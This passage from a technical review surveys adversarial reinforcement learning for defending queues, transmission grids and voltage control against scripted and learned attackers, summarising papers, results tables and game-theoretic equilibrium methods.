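For example, suppose that in the toy game the bank is unbalanced, the attacker attacks, the operator does not protect, and the bank stays unbalanced. The immediate loss is 10 − 3 = 7. If the old entry is 10, V(x′) is 12 and α is 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (7 + 0.9 × 12) = 10.78. The algorithm never estimates p, because more likely next states occur more often in step 2.

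Littman tested the method on a miniature football game on a grid of 20 squares, in which a clever opponent can block any attacking player who never randomises. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's action, for a million steps each. All four won more than 99 per cent of games against a random player. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent of these games, and the ordinary ones won none. A fully converged minimax policy would have won about half, so the minimax-Q policies were still exploitable after a million steps, even in such a small game.

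### Queues with no upper limit

A table cannot hold every possible queue length, so Zhan and Jin replace it with a formula. If nᵢ is the length of queue i after the new job has joined, their better version is

Q(x, a, b) = sum over servers of (wᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂nᵢ + wᵢ₃nᵢ² + wᵢ₄a + wᵢ₅b)

Three servers need 15 weights. Step 3 of minimax-Q adjusts these weights instead of a table entry. In a simpler version without nᵢ², the estimated damage from a misrouted job depends on which queues are longest and shortest but not on their lengths, so this version cannot represent the rise in risk as the queues grow apart.

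During training, both players follow fixed random policies chosen by the designer. As the queues grow, the attacker attacks less and the defender protects more, which keeps the queues finite. Zhan and Jin show that an exponential measure of queue length then tends to fall whenever it is large, so the averages in the learning rule stay finite as long as the formula grows more slowly than this measure. They prove that the weights converge with probability one to those of the formula that is unchanged by one step of Shapley's recursion followed by a refit. The theorem does not bound how far this formula is from the true equilibrium.

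The last step of the proof also appears to have a gap. It needs a lower bound on the force that pulls the weights back towards their limit, but the inequality before it gives only an upper bound. Q-learning with a linear formula can diverge when the data come from a different policy than the one being learned, so a general guarantee probably needs a further condition. Every run in the experiments converged.

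Zhan and Jin compared their formulas with a neural network that they trained on the same game.

| | Three servers: average loss | Three servers: agreement with network | Six servers: average loss | Six servers: agreement with network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula without squares | 1.079 | 94.2% | 1.082 | 94.1% |
| Formula with squares | 1.043 | 97.5% | 1.045 | 97.3% |
| Neural network | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |

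The formulas converged in far fewer iterations than the network, about 5,000 compared with about 240,000, and doubling the number of servers hardly changed the accuracy. But the network used as the benchmark is also a learned approximation, so the 4 per cent gap between the two doesn't show how far the formulas are from the equilibrium.

The published weights suggest that this difference matters. For three servers, the weights on a add up to 2.5 and those on b to −2.99. Protecting therefore lowers the estimated loss by 2.99 even when nobody attacks, although in the model it then only costs money. With these weights, the linear program chooses to protect in practically every state, including those where all queues are equal and an attack would change nothing. If the weights are printed correctly, the learned policy is close to "always protect", which is safe but takes little account of cost.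 The network agreed with this policy 97.5 per cent of the time, so it presumably protected nearly always too.

The training data may be part of the cause. With ten jobs in the system, the training policies produce a successful attack about 3 times in 100,000 steps, so the learner gets almost no examples of the event whose effect it has to estimate. For three servers, a designer could cap the queue lengths, solve the game exactly with Shapley's recursion, and check which policy is right.

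### Plants with thousands of variables

*Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same recursion to much larger systems. The attacker is a patient intruder in an industrial control system, and the defender keeps reconfiguring parts of the system so that what the intruder has learned goes out of date. The state is a list of n physical quantities, such as the voltages in a power network. A neural network estimates V, and its main weight matrix has about n² entries.

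Tian and colleagues reduce this number by using the fact that the players can push the state in only a few directions. An intruder enters through a few points, and a defender can reconfigure only a few components at a time (3 and 5 channels in their tests). They prove that one step of the recursion roughly preserves this structure, which lets them store the weight matrix as a product of much thinner ones. On a simulated power system with 1,000 variables, the thinnest version had 94 per cent fewer parameters and lost 2.3 per cent of the defender's utility. At 2,000 variables it needed about a twelfth of the arithmetic and ran about four times as fast. Below roughly 500 variables the method gave no advantage. The guaranteed error is about a thousand times the measured one, so an operator could not rely on the guarantee to set safety margins.

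Tian and colleagues state that their theory assumes both players observe the full state, which is rarely possible in real intrusions. Dropping that assumption makes the computation far harder. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) tests solvers for games in which the players observe the state only partially. On one small benchmark, its own method took over 7,000 times as long for a five-step game as for a two-step game, and a competing method exceeded the time limit at four steps.

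### A defender that ignores its opponent

To use minimax-Q, the defender has to record the attacker's action. Many practical systems use a simpler rule, independent Q-learning, in which the defender keeps estimates q(s, d) for each state s and each of its own actions d, and treats the attacker as part of the environment. Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025), in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, study what happens when the attacker knows that the defender learns this way.

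Their defender chooses action d with probability proportional to exp(q(s, d)/τ), where q now estimates reward and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. In the two-sensor game, suppose τ is 1 and the defender expects to lose 2 more by relying on A than on B. It then relies on A with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. An attacker that has followed the defender's experience can calculate this probability. It falsifies B and gains 5 × 0.88 = 4.40 on average, compared with 3.33 against the minimax policy.

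The attacker can also plan further ahead. Falsifying B makes B look worse to the defender and pushes the defender back towards A, where a successful attack does twice the damage. Arslantas and colleagues formalize this by treating the pair (s, q) as the state. The defender's choice probabilities depend on q, and the learning rule and the outcome of each step determine the next q. The attacker is then the only strategic player, so the game becomes a one-player problem that reinforcement learning can solve. An optimal policy always exists, but q varies continuously, so the attacker needs a neural network to estimate the value of each pair.

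The experiment has three linked assets, each either compromised or not. Each player chooses one asset or does nothing. The assets have basic values of 10, 10 and 20, which become 11, 7 and 22 once the links between them are counted. At the start, an attack on the third asset succeeds with probability 0.43 if it is unguarded, for an expected gain of 9.46, and 0.23 if the defender guards it, for an expected gain of 5.06. Even the guarded figure is higher than the expected immediate gain from attacking either of the other assets unguarded (4.40 and 3.22). The defender's table has 36 entries, one for each of four actions in nine states, including the end of the game. The attacker's network takes all 36 as input.

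Arslantas and colleagues ran 50 trials of 2,000 episodes with a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.95. The planning attacker earned more than an attacker that used independent Q-learning. It also earned more than one that knew the defender's estimates but maximised only its immediate gain, so part of the advantage comes from steering the defender and not just from predicting it. A network with three hidden layers did better than one with none. When τ rose from 0.5 to 2, the attacker's reward went up while its lead over the Q-learning attacker shrank. A higher τ makes the defender's choices more random, so the defender is harder to exploit but guards the wrong asset more often.

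### What the attacker has to know

A learned defence does not necessarily need a secret algorithm to be safe. Zhan and Jin's attacker could also know everything about the operator's algorithm, and if the learning did reach the equilibrium, the operator could even publish the resulting policy, as in the two-sensor game. Arslantas and colleagues' defender is vulnerable because its estimates leave out the opponent's choice and because it keeps learning from events that the attacker controls.

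A minimax-Q learner trained on the live system would be predictable until it settled, and Littman's experiments with challengers show that settling can take a long time. The obvious precaution is to train the defender in simulation, where the designer plays both sides and so sees every attack, and then freeze its policy. The operator must then trust the simulator and the attack set, and the defender can no longer adapt to an attack that neither contains.

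An attacker who tracks the defender's estimates needs the learning rule and its settings, the defender's reward function, and a record of every state and every defensive action. The rule and its settings are probably the easiest to get, since most designers use standard algorithms, often with settings close to the published ones, and an insider or a stolen configuration file would supply the rest. The attacker does not need the defender's starting estimates, because two tables of estimates that receive the same updates gradually converge, though with these settings the gap may close by only a quarter of a per cent per round of updates. The record of states and actions is much harder to get, because it requires lasting access to the defender's own monitoring, and an intruder with that much access may have simpler ways to do damage. Arslantas and colleagues' attacker is therefore best treated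 as a worst case for testing a design. If a defence holds up against it, the operator does not have to guess how much a real attacker knows.

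## Running a transmission grid while an opponent cuts lines

A transmission grid's controller has far more choices than one managing a bank of queues, and the attacker disconnects power lines. Much of the research on learned grid control uses RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network contests. Entrants submit a controller, which runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It can open and close lines, split a substation into two electrically separate parts and, since the summer of 2020, order generators to change their output. Switching is almost free, but the grid company must pay producers for changes in generation.

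Operators can't send power down a line of their choice. When a line opens, its power spreads over the remaining lines and may overload them. Under the rules on the contest page, *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (CodaLab, 2020), a line disconnects after a few steps above its limit, or immediately at more than twice its limit. Losing one line can therefore disconnect others. The run ends when a customer loses power or the grid splits apart. An immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, and keeping the grid running to the end scores 80, with up to 20 more points for low operating costs.

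Real operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a power station. They simulate possible losses in advance to check this. The early contests did not test for compliance, as van der Sar and colleagues point out, so a controller could do well with no reserve for a sudden failure. The organisers added an opponent to one track of the summer 2020 contest.

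### The 2020 opponent

Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe how they designed this opponent at RTE. They first write the problem as a game. With π for the controller's policy, ψ for the opponent's and R for the controller's reward at each step, the best pair of policies satisfies

π* = argmax over π of E[ΣR | π, ψ*]

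ψ* = argmin over ψ of E[ΣR | π*, ψ]

The pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum Markov game. Omnes and colleagues did not try to compute it, because the contest needed the same opponent for everyone, and training one would have required a varied set of reliable controllers for it to practise against.

Omnes and colleagues instead gave the opponent a fixed rule. Once in every 24 hours, at a random time, it cuts one of ten lines, and the controller cannot reconnect that line for four hours. The probability of choosing a line is proportional to its current loading divided by its average loading. For example, a line at 90 per cent of capacity that usually runs at 60 gets a weight of 1.5, while a line at 50 per cent that usually runs at 25 gets a weight of 2. The opponent is therefore more likely to cut lines that are unusually busy, which are not always the lines whose loss would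 do the most harm. Omnes and colleagues wanted attacks that were dangerous but also spread fairly evenly over the ten lines, so that they would be realistic and hard to predict.

The controller can treat this opponent as another source of randomness, like the weather, because the opponent reacts to the state of the grid but never changes its rule in response to the controller's policy. The max-min problem therefore becomes an ordinary single-player reinforcement-learning problem. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020) gives the practical reason for this kind of simplification, which is that a learner converges more easily against a fixed opponent. The organisers also told entrants in advance how the opponent worked.

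### Scores with and without the opponent

Omnes and colleagues ran several entries in two contests on the same 36-substation grid, the first without the opponent and the second with it.

| Controller | Built for | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rl_agnet | later contest | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | later contest | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | later contest | 73.73 | 45.00 |
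| zenghsh3 | earlier contest | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Only reconnects lines | baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 |

Against the opponent, rl_agnet lost about a seventh of its score and zenghsh3 lost two thirds. The controller lujixiang had the highest score in the contest without the opponent but came third in the contest with it. Omnes and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that training against the opponent helps, though they caution that they had only one strong controller from the earlier contest. The comparison is also complicated because zenghsh3 came from a contest that had no opponent and, unlike the later one, did not allow changes in generation.

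The scores are also weak evidence of whether a controller satisfies the N-1 rule. The 24 test runs last a week each, so a controller faces at most 168 attacks. The rule covers every line at every moment, or about 484,000 cases across the 24 runs, with ten lines and 2,016 steps a week. Omnes and colleagues simulated all of these cases for the leading controllers and counted how often losing a line would cause an overload before the controller could respond. When combining the counts, they gave the worst fifth of the lines 95 per cent of the weight.

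Only rl_agnet clearly beat the baseline that just reconnects lines. The other two controllers from the later contest, binbinchen and lujixiang, did about as well as this baseline, despite scoring four to five times as much against the opponent. Omnes and colleagues suspect that these two rely on repairing the damage after an attack. That works against one cut a day, but could fail if a second failure happens during the repair.

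### What a best response to one opponent guarantees

Let J(π, ψ) be the expected score when controller π meets opponent ψ, and let v be the highest score that any controller can guarantee against all opponents. Suppose that training succeeds completely and finds π₀, the best response to a fixed opponent ψ₀. Then

min over ψ of J(π₀, ψ) ≤ v ≤ J(π₀, ψ₀)

The left side holds because no controller can guarantee more than v. The right side holds because the minimax controller scores at least v against ψ₀, and π₀ does at least as well. The training score is therefore optimistic, since it is at least v and π₀ may guarantee much less.

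Randomness in the opponent gives some protection. If the opponent cuts each of ten lines equally often and the average damage is 2 points per attack, the average damage from cutting any one line can't exceed 20, because that line alone would then push the overall average above 2. But that limit is ten times the overall average, and it assumes that attacks come at random times, so it doesn't cover an attacker who waits for the worst hour of the week.

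The equilibrium policy π* is robust to every opponent, but not every best response to the optimal opponent ψ* is, although Omnes and colleagues write that a controller robust to ψ* is robust to every opponent. In the two-sensor game, always relying on A does as well against the equilibrium attacker as the minimax policy, yet it loses 10 to an attacker who always falsifies A. Training against a fixed opponent is therefore not enough, even if that opponent is optimal, which is why alternating schemes of the kind used for frequency control let both sides keep learning.

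### An attacker that learns

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, replaced the scripted opponent with a trained one. They froze a contest-winning controller and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to minimise the controller's reward. The attacker could cut one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, choosing from roughly a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues left out lines whose loss causes an immediate blackout, so the attacks were milder than they could have been.

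Two controllers that won contests in 2020 were tested on 36-substation grids. The KAIST controller had won the contest without an opponent, and the PARL controller had won the one with an opponent. Each run lasted at most 864 steps, or three simulated days.

| Attacker | KAIST: score | KAIST: steps before blackout | PARL: reward (thousands) | PARL: steps before blackout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
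| None | 41.2 | 738 | 772.9 | 864 |
| Random line | −67.6 | 55 | 94.7 | 104 |
| Random, weighted by load | −69.7 | 44 | 139.9 | 155 |
| Learned | −80.8 | 35 | 6.0 | 7 |

Most of the damage to the KAIST controller came from being attacked at all, and the attacker's learning added little. With the PARL controller, a learned attacker brought the grid down after about 35 minutes, compared with nine to thirteen hours without learning. The weighted random attacker resembles the one in the contest that PARL had won, but it strikes almost six times as often, which alone was enough to end a three-day run on the first day.

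In these tests the attacker had the controller's parameters, but Pan and colleagues also tested an attacker without them. It trained a substitute controller, learned to attack the substitute, and then used the same attack policy on the real target. An attacker trained against the KAIST controller reduced the score of a different contest entry, the NANYANG controller, from 2.7 to −64.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping the controller's code secret is not a sufficient defence.

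In the same test, the learned attackers fell short of the worst case. An attacker trained directly on the NANYANG controller brought it down only to −50.6, whereas a true best response would have done at least as much damage as any other attacker. The measured losses are therefore lower bounds on the damage a better attacker could do.

Pan and colleagues define the full defence problem as finding the controller that performs best against its worst-case attacker. They leave that problem to future work and keep the attacker fixed, citing evidence that alternating training converges slowly and does not add robustness. They trained the KAIST controller for 100 rounds without an attacker and another 100 against a fixed one. The table gives the number of steps before blackout.

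| Trained against | No attack | Random, weighted by load | Learned attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attacker | 738 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line | 746 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, weighted by load | 776 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker raised the score in every test, including the one with no attack, where it went from 41.2 to 56.3. The extra rounds of training can't explain the gain, because the controllers trained on random cuts got them too. Training against random cuts helped against random cuts but not against the learned attacker. The 2020 contest used a random opponent, so a good score there may not mean that a controller can withstand a learned attacker.

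But the learned attacker in the last column is the one the controller trained against. Unlike Littman, who trained new challengers in the football game, Pan and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the improved controller. So the 333 steps, a little over a day, show only how well the controller handles that attacker. A new attacker might find other weak lines.

### Has anyone solved the full game since?

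The studies of Omnes and of Pan are five years old or more, and the controllers they tested are long out of date, but the contest opponent apparently still follows a script, at least for grids of this size. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 edition, organised by the EU-funded project AI4REALNET. The contest uses a grid with 118 nodes and 186 lines, and the opponent can attack 22 of those lines, spread over three regions. In each region, attacks come about 32 hours apart and last two hours on average, and the most heavily loaded line is four times as likely to be the target as the least loaded.

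The scripted opponent abandons its attack in a region if any attackable line there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore have their controller keep one such line out of service in each region whenever the loading allows. Over 764 week-long runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed runs from 679 to 706. Sixty runs succeeded only with the tactic, and 33 succeeded only without it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues note that the figures measure exposure to attacks, not resistance to them. An attacker free to choose another line could exploit the loss of spare capacity.

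Their controller simulates candidate actions ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It is not learned, and the learned components they tried brought no detectable benefit. But a learner trained against the same opponent would have the same incentive to use the loophole, and its designers might not notice. As a next step, Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose opponents that have their own objectives, information and resources, and that adapt when they attack and what they target.

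Other recent work has mostly improved the controller and kept a simple opponent. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025), which combines a language model with reinforcement learning, still uses the 2020 opponent as one of its tests. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a rule-based opponent cuts heavily loaded lines.

Training a controller and an attacker in alternation is difficult partly because the controller's half of the problem is already hard, and its training would have to be repeated for each new attacker. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) counts 66,978 possible actions on a 36-substation grid. A search that simulates candidate actions one step ahead takes 184 milliseconds per decision. The paper's learned filter, which predicts the overload after each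 action and passes on the best 512, takes less than one millisecond and achieves 94.6 per cent of the search's reward.

Researchers have made more progress on smaller versions of the game. In *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025), the attacker cuts up to k lines once, and the operator responds as well as possible. Neural networks approximate the operator's response so that a solver can search for the worst set of cuts. This is a true max-min problem, but it covers only one moment and excludes attacks that split the grid into islands. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) models a game played over time on virtual power plants, which are groups of small generators and batteries that an operator runs as one plant. It proves that an equilibrium exists, but not that the learning reaches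 it.

*ROAM* (2026) tests grid defenders that keep reconfiguring the system, as Tian and colleagues' defender does. One measure of protection was 2.6 times worse against a fully trained attacker than against simpler ones for one defender on a 14-node grid, and 1.9 times worse for another on a 57-node grid. Tests against simpler attackers can therefore still greatly overstate how well a defender protects the grid.

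### Falsified inputs and the EU's AI Act

An intruder can also alter the data the controller receives instead of cutting lines. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested this on the contest's 14-node grid with a pre-trained controller. They intend the controller only to recommend actions to a human dispatcher, but the test has no dispatcher, so it shows what happens when every recommendation is carried out.

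One study compared three sources of false readings. The first makes random errors, such as a missing measurement. The second estimates at every step which small changes would make the controller rate its preferred action lower. The third uses reinforcement learning to decide when and how to interfere. The controller kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and running time against the small changes, and did the same against random errors unless they came at every step. Against the learned attacker, it kept less than 30 per cent of both.

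The attacker that interfered at every step was much weaker than the one that had learned when to attack. It changed fewer than 2 of the controller's actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 53 for the learned attacker. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a wind farm. One controller did well with correct readings and against one attacker, but in four other cases it lost nearly all its advantage over a farm that does not steer its turbines. The strongest attacker came from self-play, in which both sides learn against each other.

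Tjhay and colleagues limit the small changes to 10 per cent of each reading. They take the figure from earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, according to which the grid's state estimation, the program that reconciles measurements and flags inconsistent ones, cannot detect changes up to that size. It is a borrowed assumption about one detector, and a different detector would need a different bound. The learned attacker can also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which is well outside 10 per cent. Tjhay and colleagues do not separate the damage from these crude changes from the damage done within the bound, so the fall below 30 per cent does not show what an undetectable attacker could achieve. (The theory of games with corrupted readings comes under "Controlling voltage when the measurements may be false".)

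Tjhay and colleagues offer their tests as a way to check compliance with Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for high-risk systems to have measures against, among other things, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article gives no method for measuring robustness, and the 10 per cent is not a legal limit. The researchers also link two of their measures to properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks. How often false readings change the controller's action corresponds to stability, and how long the grid survives corresponds to reachability.

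They leave open what result should count as a pass, and suggest that designers settle this with the people who make the decisions. Designers have some time to do so, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A pass mark would also have to specify the attacker, because the same controller would pass a 90 per cent threshold against the small changes and fail it badly against the learned attacker. A stronger attacker than either may exist.

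## Controlling voltage when the measurements may be false

A distribution grid carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Its operator must keep the voltage near the nominal value along every line, usually within 5 per cent. The voltage falls with distance from the substation when customers draw power and rises where rooftop solar panels feed power in. Operators correct it with adjustable transformers, capacitor banks, batteries and the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. Capacitors and inverters supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work but still shifts the voltage. Engineers call the task volt-var control, after the var, the unit of reactive power.

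The attacker in this game changes only the controller's measurements, rather than disturbing the system directly as in the frequency game. This does harm only if it makes the controller act wrongly. For example, a false low reading can make the controller raise a voltage that is already too high.

### Training on false voltage readings

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) simulates this attack on the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network, with 20 solar systems added. Once an hour, the controller reads the voltages, the charge of the batteries and its previous settings, then chooses new settings for every device. A neural network estimates the value of each action, as in Q-learning. The attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1 of the nominal voltage but cannot change the other data. The permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05 times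 nominal, so the attacker can make a node at the top of the range appear to be at the bottom.

Both attacks in the study use full knowledge of the controller's neural network to push it towards the action it rates worst. One changes the readings in a single step, and the other refines the change over 20 smaller steps. The table covers 50 simulated days, or 1,200 hourly decisions. A reward closer to zero is better.

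| Controller trained on | Reward, no attack | Reward, one-step attack | Violations, one-step attack | Reward, 20-step attack | Violations, 20-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True readings only | −7.11 | −23.34 | 3,000 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| One-step attack | −6.88 | −9.43 | 0 | −10.35 | 257 |
| 20-step attack | −6.73 | −9.16 | 0 | −8.49 | 0 |

The controller trained on true readings had 650 voltage violations without an attack and eight times as many under the 20-step attack. That attack caused more violations than the one-step attack but did less damage to the reward, which also counts power losses and switching. It also changed the readings less, with 44 per cent of the altered readings at the 0.1 limit, compared with 92 per cent for the one-step attack. Training against the 20-step attack removed every violation under both attacks. It also improved the reward without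 an attack, and Chung and Zhang suggest this may be because the false readings made the controller explore more.

However, the tests used the same two attacks and the same error limit as the training. Both attacks also target only the current decision, not the sequence of decisions over the day. Writing the problem as a game helps show what a stronger test would be.

### The game of false reports

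Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call the problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the attacker sees the true state s and sends the controller a report ŝ, which must come from the attack set B(s). The controller sees only ŝ and takes action a with probability π(a | ŝ). The next state and the reward depend on a and the true state s. In Chung and Zhang's study, B(s) contains every set of readings within 0.1 of the true ones.

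For a fixed policy π without memory, the value V(s) under the strongest attack satisfies a worst-case Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The inner sum runs over the next states s′. The report ŝ affects only the choice of action, while p and R depend on the true state s. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess at V converges to the solution, for the same reason that Shapley's recursion converges.

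The equation can evaluate a policy but not find the best one. Shapley's recursion can find the best policy because it solves a separate small game for each state. Here, the controller has to act the same way in every true state that can produce the same report, so the games at different states cannot be solved separately. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the controller may need to randomise, and that a memoryless policy that is best from every state may not exist.

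With the policy fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem, where its action is the report and its reward is the controller's loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained attackers this way, using reinforcement learning on four simulated robots. An ordinarily trained four-legged robot scored 5,687 without an attack. An earlier attack that followed the gradient of the controller's value estimates reduced this to 4,934, and the learned attacker reduced it to −872, meaning the robot walked backwards. Training such an attacker requires running the controller many times, but not access to its neural network.

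Chung and Zhang did not test their controllers against a learned attacker, so their result of zero violations may not hold against one. There is also reason for caution because the 2020 paper found that adding falsified states to the training data usually made learning unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. Chung and Zhang use a version of this method, though they reduce the instability by starting the attacks at episode 1,000 of 9,000 and then attacking only half the time.

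The learning rule also differs from the worst-case equation in how it estimates the value of the next hour. It uses the value of the false readings, as if they were the grid's true state. In the equation, the false readings affect the action, but the value comes from the true state. The network's estimates are therefore not worst-case values of this game, even if the resulting policy works well.

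Another defence is to train the policy so that similar readings lead to similar actions. The 2020 paper proves that the most an attacker can take from the controller is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest change in action probabilities)

The bound depends on how much the controller's action probabilities can change between a true state and any allowed report, on a scale from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.995, the value Chung and Zhang use, the bound multiplies this change by about 79,600 times the largest reward. No attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 400 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if false reports change the probabilities by less than about 0.005. If a controller always picks its highest-rated action, the change is either 0 or 1, so the bound is informative only if no allowed report changes the action.

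Choosing similar actions for similar readings is also not always enough to protect a controller against false measurements. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The wide bridge is the better choice in fog, and the traveller has to plan for this before reaching either bridge.

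### What memory adds

A controller can also compare each report with the information it already has. Suppose that the voltage on a feeder alternates between high and low at every step, whatever the controller does. The controller receives a reward of 1 for lowering a high voltage or raising a low one, and 0 for doing the opposite. The attacker may report either value at any time.

A controller without memory has two numbers to choose: the probability h of lowering the voltage after the report "high", and the probability l of lowering it after the report "low". When the voltage is really high, the attacker sends whichever report makes lowering less likely, so the controller earns min(h, l). When it is really low, the controller earns 1 − max(h, l). The average over the two is

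½ [min(h, l) + 1 − max(h, l)] = ½ (1 − |h − l|)

This is at most 1/2, and reaches 1/2 only when h = l, meaning the controller ignores the reports. A controller that treats them as true (h = 1, l = 0) gets 0.

Now suppose the controller can count steps and knows that the voltage starts high. It ignores the reports, lowers the voltage at odd steps and raises it at even steps, and earns 1 at every step.

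Counting works only because the controller knows where the voltage started. If both starting voltages are equally likely, the attacker can report "high" at every step, so the reports carry no information. The controller also does not see its rewards, so no amount of memory will raise its average reward above 1/2. A real operator would usually have some information that is hard to falsify, such as the time of day.

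Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested memory on the simulated robots by training the controller and attacker in turn, with and without a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Each score below is the lowest under six types of attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker | Four-legged robot | Running robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no memory | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
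| Ordinary, with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| Against a learned attacker, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| Against a learned attacker, with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| The same, also trained to act alike on similar readings | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone made little difference, and it made results worse on the running robot. Memory helped on all four tasks once the controller trained against a learned attacker. The two defences work best together (last row), especially on the four-legged robot, which has 111 readings an attacker can falsify.

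Training the controller and attacker in turn takes about twice as many simulated steps, because each needs its own practice against the other. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by not training a separate attacker. The attacker's values are the controller's values with the sign reversed, so they compute the attacker's reports directly from the controller's estimates.

### A game with one-sided information

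None of these training methods guarantees an equilibrium. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) shows when one exists for players with memory and how to compute it approximately.

They first prove that, even with memory, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. In the alternating voltage example, if the attacker always reports "high", the controller receives the same reports whether the voltage started high or low, so it acts with the same probabilities in both cases. The right action in one case is the wrong one in the other, so a policy that earns 1 per step from a high start earns 0 from a low start.

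The proof in the paper uses a three-state example from the 2020 paper. With γ = 0.99, always taking one particular action earns 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, while choosing the action by coin toss earns 50 from all three. A policy that was best from every state would have to earn 100 from the first two and at least 50 from the third. To earn anything from the third state, it must try the other action at some point. But when the system starts in one of the first two states, an attacker can fake the reports that lead up to that point, and the policy then earns less than 100.

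If the players know the probability of each starting state, an equilibrium always exists, and the controller's policies with the best worst case are exactly its equilibrium policies. A grid operator would therefore need a reasonable estimate of the feeder's condition before the day begins, and that estimate could not come from readings the attacker can change.

To compute the equilibrium, Kaplowitz and colleagues turn the problem into a one-sided partially observable game, in which one player sees everything except its opponent's current move, while the opponent sees only its own actions and some observations. They split each step in two. The attacker chooses the report in the first half while the controller waits, and the controller acts in the second half while the attacker waits. Each half-step is discounted by √γ, so a full step is still discounted by γ.

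Solvers for these games replace the controller's history with a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given what the controller has seen and done. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) gave the first algorithm of this kind, for games in which pursuers search for an evader who can see them. The method in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief and tightens them by solving a series of one-step games.

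In the voltage example, the belief is the probability q that the voltage is high now. With γ = 0.9, the value of the game is 10 × max(q, 1 − q), which is 10 if the controller is certain and 5 if q = 1/2. Suppose the solver starts at q = 1/2 with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 10. The controller earns 0.5 at this step and remains just as uncertain at the next, so each update replaces a bound v with 0.5 + 0.9v. The bounds become 0.5 and 9.5, then 0.95 and 9.05, and after 66 updates they are less than 0.01 apart. In larger games, the solver concentrates on the beliefs that contribute most to the remaining gap. When the gap at the starting belief is below a chosen ε, neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy.

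Kaplowitz and colleagues ran the solver on one processor core of a laptop, using random games with four actions per step:

| Steps | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 seconds |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 seconds |

The largest game needed 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Every two extra steps multiplied the solving time by at least 18. At that rate, solving a day of 24 hourly decisions would take tens of thousands of years, even with only four actions per step, and Chung and Zhang's controller has far more. Merging states that behave alike can make solving much faster, and it let the solver finish 12 steps of the video game Freeway in about two seconds.

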